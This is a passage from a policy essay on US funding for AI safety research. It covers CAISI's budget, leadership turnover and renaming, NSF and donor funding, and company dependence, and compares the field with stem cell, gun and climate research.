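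The centre's work changed less than its name. It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. Testing had also been part of the old institute's job, and companies took part voluntarily under both administrations.

For FY2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current funding at $11.0 million. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's British counterpart receives about eight times as much.

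For FY2027 the president asked to increase CAISI's funding to $28.0 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If the centre's money comes from those programmes, the rest of their work would lose about $132 million. The House committee proposed slightly less for the laboratories than the president did. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion for NIST in total, and its summary has no figure for the centre. Congress has not finished the FY2027 bills, so the increase is still only a request.

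Some members of Congress want to give CAISI much more money. The House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), reported that an AI bill Obernolte co-wrote would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, and that he hoped to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. An authorisation does not itself provide money, so the appropriations committees would still have to find the $100 million, about nine times what the centre gets now.

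The centre has had trouble keeping leaders and staff. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump had ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order.

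University researchers depend more on the NSF. In 2023 it opened a competition called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for research on keeping AI systems safe in conditions they were not trained for. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped pay for it. The first awards totaled $10.9 million, and the NSF planned to spend about $20 million over two years. The donor added to the agency's budget rather than replacing lost federal money, and got the agency's peer review in return.

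The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, also funds work on making AI systems reliable, but usually doesn't call it safety research. Nobody can therefore calculate a precise federal total for safety research, but it is tiny compared with federal spending on AI as a tool. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a project to speed up science with AI, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The White House's science adviser told Congress in July that federal research funding overall would fall in 2027, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. An administration can therefore spend heavily on AI but little on research into its dangers.

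### What donors and companies pay

Private donors already spend more than CAISI does. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to award about $40 million over five months, almost four times the centre's annual budget. In 2023 four leading AI companies and several philanthropic partners announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers.

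Companies probably spend even more on their own safety teams, but they do not publish comparable figures. To use invented numbers, a company with 100 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend $100 million a year, about nine times CAISI's budget. Several companies compete for these researchers, so the industry's total could easily be a few hundred million dollars.

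Companies can also easily withdraw their funding. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the alignment of future systems a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team never received close to that amount, and OpenAI had already dissolved the team by the time of the report. No appropriations law or court protected the commitment.

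AI safety is a small field. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time, about 600 of them on technical research.

### The four fields side by side

| | Embryonic stem cells | Gun violence | Climate science | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal share of funding | About half from public sources after 2001 | Federal grants behind 29% of original articles, 2000–2013 | Most of it; about $4.2 billion in FY2023 | Small; about $11 million for CAISI, plus NSF and defence grants |
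| Source of opposition | The moral status of the embryo | Gun rights, and suspicion that the research was advocacy | The cost of limiting fossil fuels | Fear that safety rules will slow American AI or serve as cover for censorship |
| Organised opponents | The Catholic Church and anti-abortion groups | The NRA and its allies | Parts of the energy industry and allied politicians | Some investors and companies, who mostly oppose regulation and not research |
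| Defenders in both parties | Yes | Few Republicans after 1996, until 2018 | Yes for satellites and forecasting, fewer for climate grants | Yes for security testing; less clear for other topics |
| Need for government data or access | Little | Some, such as records of traced guns | Very great | Little government data, but great need for access to companies' models |
| Size of the field | Nearly 1,000 papers by the end of 2008 | About a dozen regular authors in 2016; 700 people at a 2023 conference | Thousands of scientists | About 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 |

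AI safety is closest to gun research in size. A field of this size can shrink sharply if a few funders lose interest and grow quickly when money arrives. But gun researchers in the 2000s had few alternatives when they lost funding, whereas an AI safety researcher who loses a grant may get a company job offer at several times the salary. A federal cut might therefore lead AI safety researchers to change employers rather than leave the field.

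Where researchers went would still matter. A university researcher usually decides what to study and can publish an embarrassing result. Company managers can choose the subject and delay or refuse publication. If 50 academics moved to company laboratories, the number of safety researchers would stay the same, but 50 fewer of them could criticise those companies freely.

CAISI also mainly employs its own testers, whereas the NIH in stem cells and the CDC in gun research mostly paid outside scientists. This makes it more like a small forecasting office than a grant programme. Closing it would reduce the number of published papers only slightly, but the government would lose the group that companies are used to letting examine their systems.

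### When the companies under study also pay

AI safety research depends more heavily on the industry it studies than any of the three older fields did. Biotechnology and drug companies paid for some stem cell research, and oil companies have paid for university research on energy and climate, but gun makers were never a major funder of research on shootings. AI companies can also refuse to let outsiders study their newest systems, whereas oil companies could not stop climate scientists from measuring temperatures.

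The companies also support some government work on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. AI companies and academic institutions also signed a letter, led by the advocacy group ARI, supporting a larger NIST budget. A company can gain from a credible government test because customers may trust the result, and one federal tester may be easier to deal with than a different law in each state, whereas the NRA saw no such benefits in the CDC's gun studies.

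That support may not last after a bad result. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing plays if companies also set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. Companies can limit what those evaluators see and stop using them. The article contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. The comparison is fair for a finished product, but unlike a car, which anyone can buy, an unreleased model is available only to its developer.

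Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Thirty days is too short to apply for a grant, pass peer review and hire a researcher, so only testers who already have jobs, computers and security clearances can use the access. Losing experienced staff could therefore harm this testing more than a modest budget cut would.

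Computing power creates a similar dependence. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the NSF started a centre in September 2026 to widen researchers' access to it. The centre helps scientists whose universities cannot afford their own computing power, but gives them no right to examine a company's private models. Climate scientists can use NASA's public satellite data, whereas AI safety researchers with free computing may be able to study only the models that companies choose to release.

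### Are the parties dividing over AI safety?

Neither party has taken a settled position against AI safety research. A Republican president renamed the government's safety institute and later asked to more than double its budget. His July 2025 AI Action Plan supported research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. In Congress, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on CAISI. In November, two Democrats and a Republican became co-chairs of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

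The parties disagree more about regulation. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan has been reworking another AI bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. People who favour light regulation argue that strict rules based on speculative dangers would burden small companies, protect large ones and help China catch up. Supporters of stricter rules answer that the public cannot judge those dangers if companies test themselves. Investors and technology executives have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who favour light regulation.

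This dispute could spread to the research, as the disputes over guns and climate did. In an exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Public attention can bring funding, as it did for gun research after the Parkland shooting, but it can also make a study more useful to one side's campaign and so more suspect to the other. Climate research also began with bipartisan support, so the present agreement on AI safety is only weak evidence that it will last through the next decade.

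### Which topics national security protects

The best-protected AI safety research addresses what members of both parties regard as threats to the country. CAISI's FY2027 request covers testing for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological threats, and the study of leading Chinese models. CAISI also leads a taskforce on national security testing that included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would check for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

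Other subjects have fewer defenders in the administration. The same AI Action Plan that supported interpretability directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Suppose one researcher studies whether a chatbot helps people make a toxin, and another studies whether the same chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. The first can describe her work as national security, while an official might see the second as pursuing a political agenda.

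Climate science had a similar division, since hurricane forecasting was easier to defend than small climate grants. But agencies may keep the results of security research secret, a drawback that weather forecasting does not have. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A field could therefore gain federal money but publish much less of its research. Officials have a good reason to withhold a test that explains how to make a weapon, but that reason applies to few of the questions researchers ask about AI.

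### Would vague conditions deter researchers?

The CDC nearly stopped funding gun studies under a rider that did not forbid them. AI safety has no such rider, but some researchers have received vague instructions. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent scientists working with the AI Safety Institute a new agreement that dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". It isn't obvious what counts as ideological bias. A study showing that a model treats men and women differently could count as evidence of bias or as an example of the ideology officials want removed.

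The officials above them also have incentives similar to those at the CDC. Gun research was 6% of the injury centre's budget, so officials could give it up to protect the rest. CAISI's $11.0 million equals 1.3% of NIST's laboratory funding, and if Congress or the White House turned against CAISI, a NIST director might give it up for the same reason. For now, though, the president wants to enlarge CAISI while cutting much of the agency, so a director who neglected it would displease him.

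Half of the NIH grantees who answered Kempner's survey had removed risky words from later proposals. AI safety researchers could easily do the same, since they can often describe work on "safety" as work on "security" or "reliability". The government made the same change when it renamed the centre. Rewording would probably preserve tests for cyberattacks, but it would help less with research on discrimination, because the subject itself attracts suspicion.

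The best evidence against this lesson would come from comparing applications, because a list of awards doesn't show what researchers decided not to propose. One could count NSF proposals on AI security and on AI fairness before and after 2025, including withdrawn ones, and do the same for two related subjects that no official had criticised. If fairness proposals kept pace with the others, the vague instructions did little harm. If fairness proposals fell while security proposals grew, researchers were probably avoiding the subject, although some might have found better opportunities elsewhere.

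Private rules can deter people in the same way. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research, because a researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may lose her account or face legal action. They wanted companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. A new government cannot create or solve this problem just by changing the budget.

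### Would other money arrive late and favour rich institutions?

Stem cell researchers waited more than four years for substitute funding from state grants, and gun researchers waited over twenty for a substantial private programme. AI safety researchers would probably not wait as long, because large donors already fund the field and have staff who know it. These donors could expand an existing programme within months if they wanted to.

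States have also acted before any large federal withdrawal. In November 2026 New York launched an AI testing programme at Binghamton University. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls it the country's first state-run programme of this kind. New York could start quickly because it already had computers from its $500 million Empire AI partnership, which more than 80 scientists will use for the testing. But the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't replace a federal tester that sees models before release.

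The second part of the lesson, that private money favours rich institutions, seems more likely to apply. Stem cell donors gave most to universities such as Harvard that already had laboratories and fundraisers. AI safety donors have similar reasons to choose groups with computing power, a record of results and contacts at AI companies. A scientist at a small state university may have none of these, and a federal competition is one of the few places where strangers would judge her proposal on its merits. The NSF programme was small, but losing it would hurt her much more than it would hurt a researcher at Stanford.

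Donations to the field also depend more on the technology industry than they seem to. Many donors made their money in technology, and some hold shares in the companies that would also pay for safety research. A fall in AI stocks could reduce company budgets and donations in the same year. Federal funding follows the stock market less closely, but elections put it at risk.

The lesson would be wrong for AI safety if donors replaced a federal cut within a year and researchers outside the richest universities received at least their old share. Showing this would require following the people who lost federal money to see who was still doing the same research two years later, since funding totals alone would not be enough.

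Even a short delay might do more harm than in the older fields. American stem cell research took about six years to recover most of its lost ground. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a leading system can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. Later estimates were closer to four months, and I use that figure here because it is the slower rate.

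At that rate, the length of the tasks that systems can do doubles three times a year. If a grant lapsed for a year, systems that could do one-hour tasks when it ended would do eight-hour tasks by the time funding returned. A six-year recovery would cover 18 doublings, or a factor of more than 260,000. Nobody should take that projection literally, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. But even after one year, a researcher might find that tasks had become too long for her method of reading every step of an agent's work.

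Fast progress in AI can also make a funding gap less harmful. Researchers don't need to go back and test models that nobody uses any more, and AI tools may help them catch up. The lasting damage would come from decisions that companies and governments made without those tests, and from the loss of students who chose other careers.

### Would an appropriation reach the work?

The lesson from climate science in 2025 and 2026 applies most directly to AI safety, because CAISI and the NSF are under the same administration that delayed or redirected money for the climate agencies. The wording of CAISI's funding is also weak, since "up to $10 million" lets NIST spend less without going below what Congress asked for, and the amount appears in the statement accompanying the law. The $55 million minimum for NIST's wider AI work gives Congress a firmer basis for complaint, but NIST could meet it without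 spending anything on CAISI.

Timing may be a smaller problem for NIST than it was for foreign aid. Congress has usually allowed NIST to keep its main research money until it is spent. When Congress does this, a president cannot simply wait for the money to expire on 30 September, though he could still hold it for months. According to Gates and Szakal, the agency's FY2026 budget timeline includes a stage in which the executive branch reviews the spending plan after Congress has passed the law.

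CAISI also shows that funding may not be enough. The administration asked for a larger budget for the centre in the same year that it lost two directors and stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials there have recently had to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters, citing *The Information*, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official told *The Information* that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

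Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Either could happen without changing how the budget looks. The Impoundment Control Act can force an agency to spend an appropriation, but it does not require the agency to publish its findings.

The lesson would look weaker if, by the end of FY2027, NIST had spent the centre's full amount, filled its senior posts and resumed publishing test results, including some that companies disliked. If the centre received $28 million and published nothing, that would support the lesson, even though the president and Congress had both agreed to the money. Congress could learn more by asking each quarter how many testers the centre employs and how many reports it has finished than from the appropriation alone.
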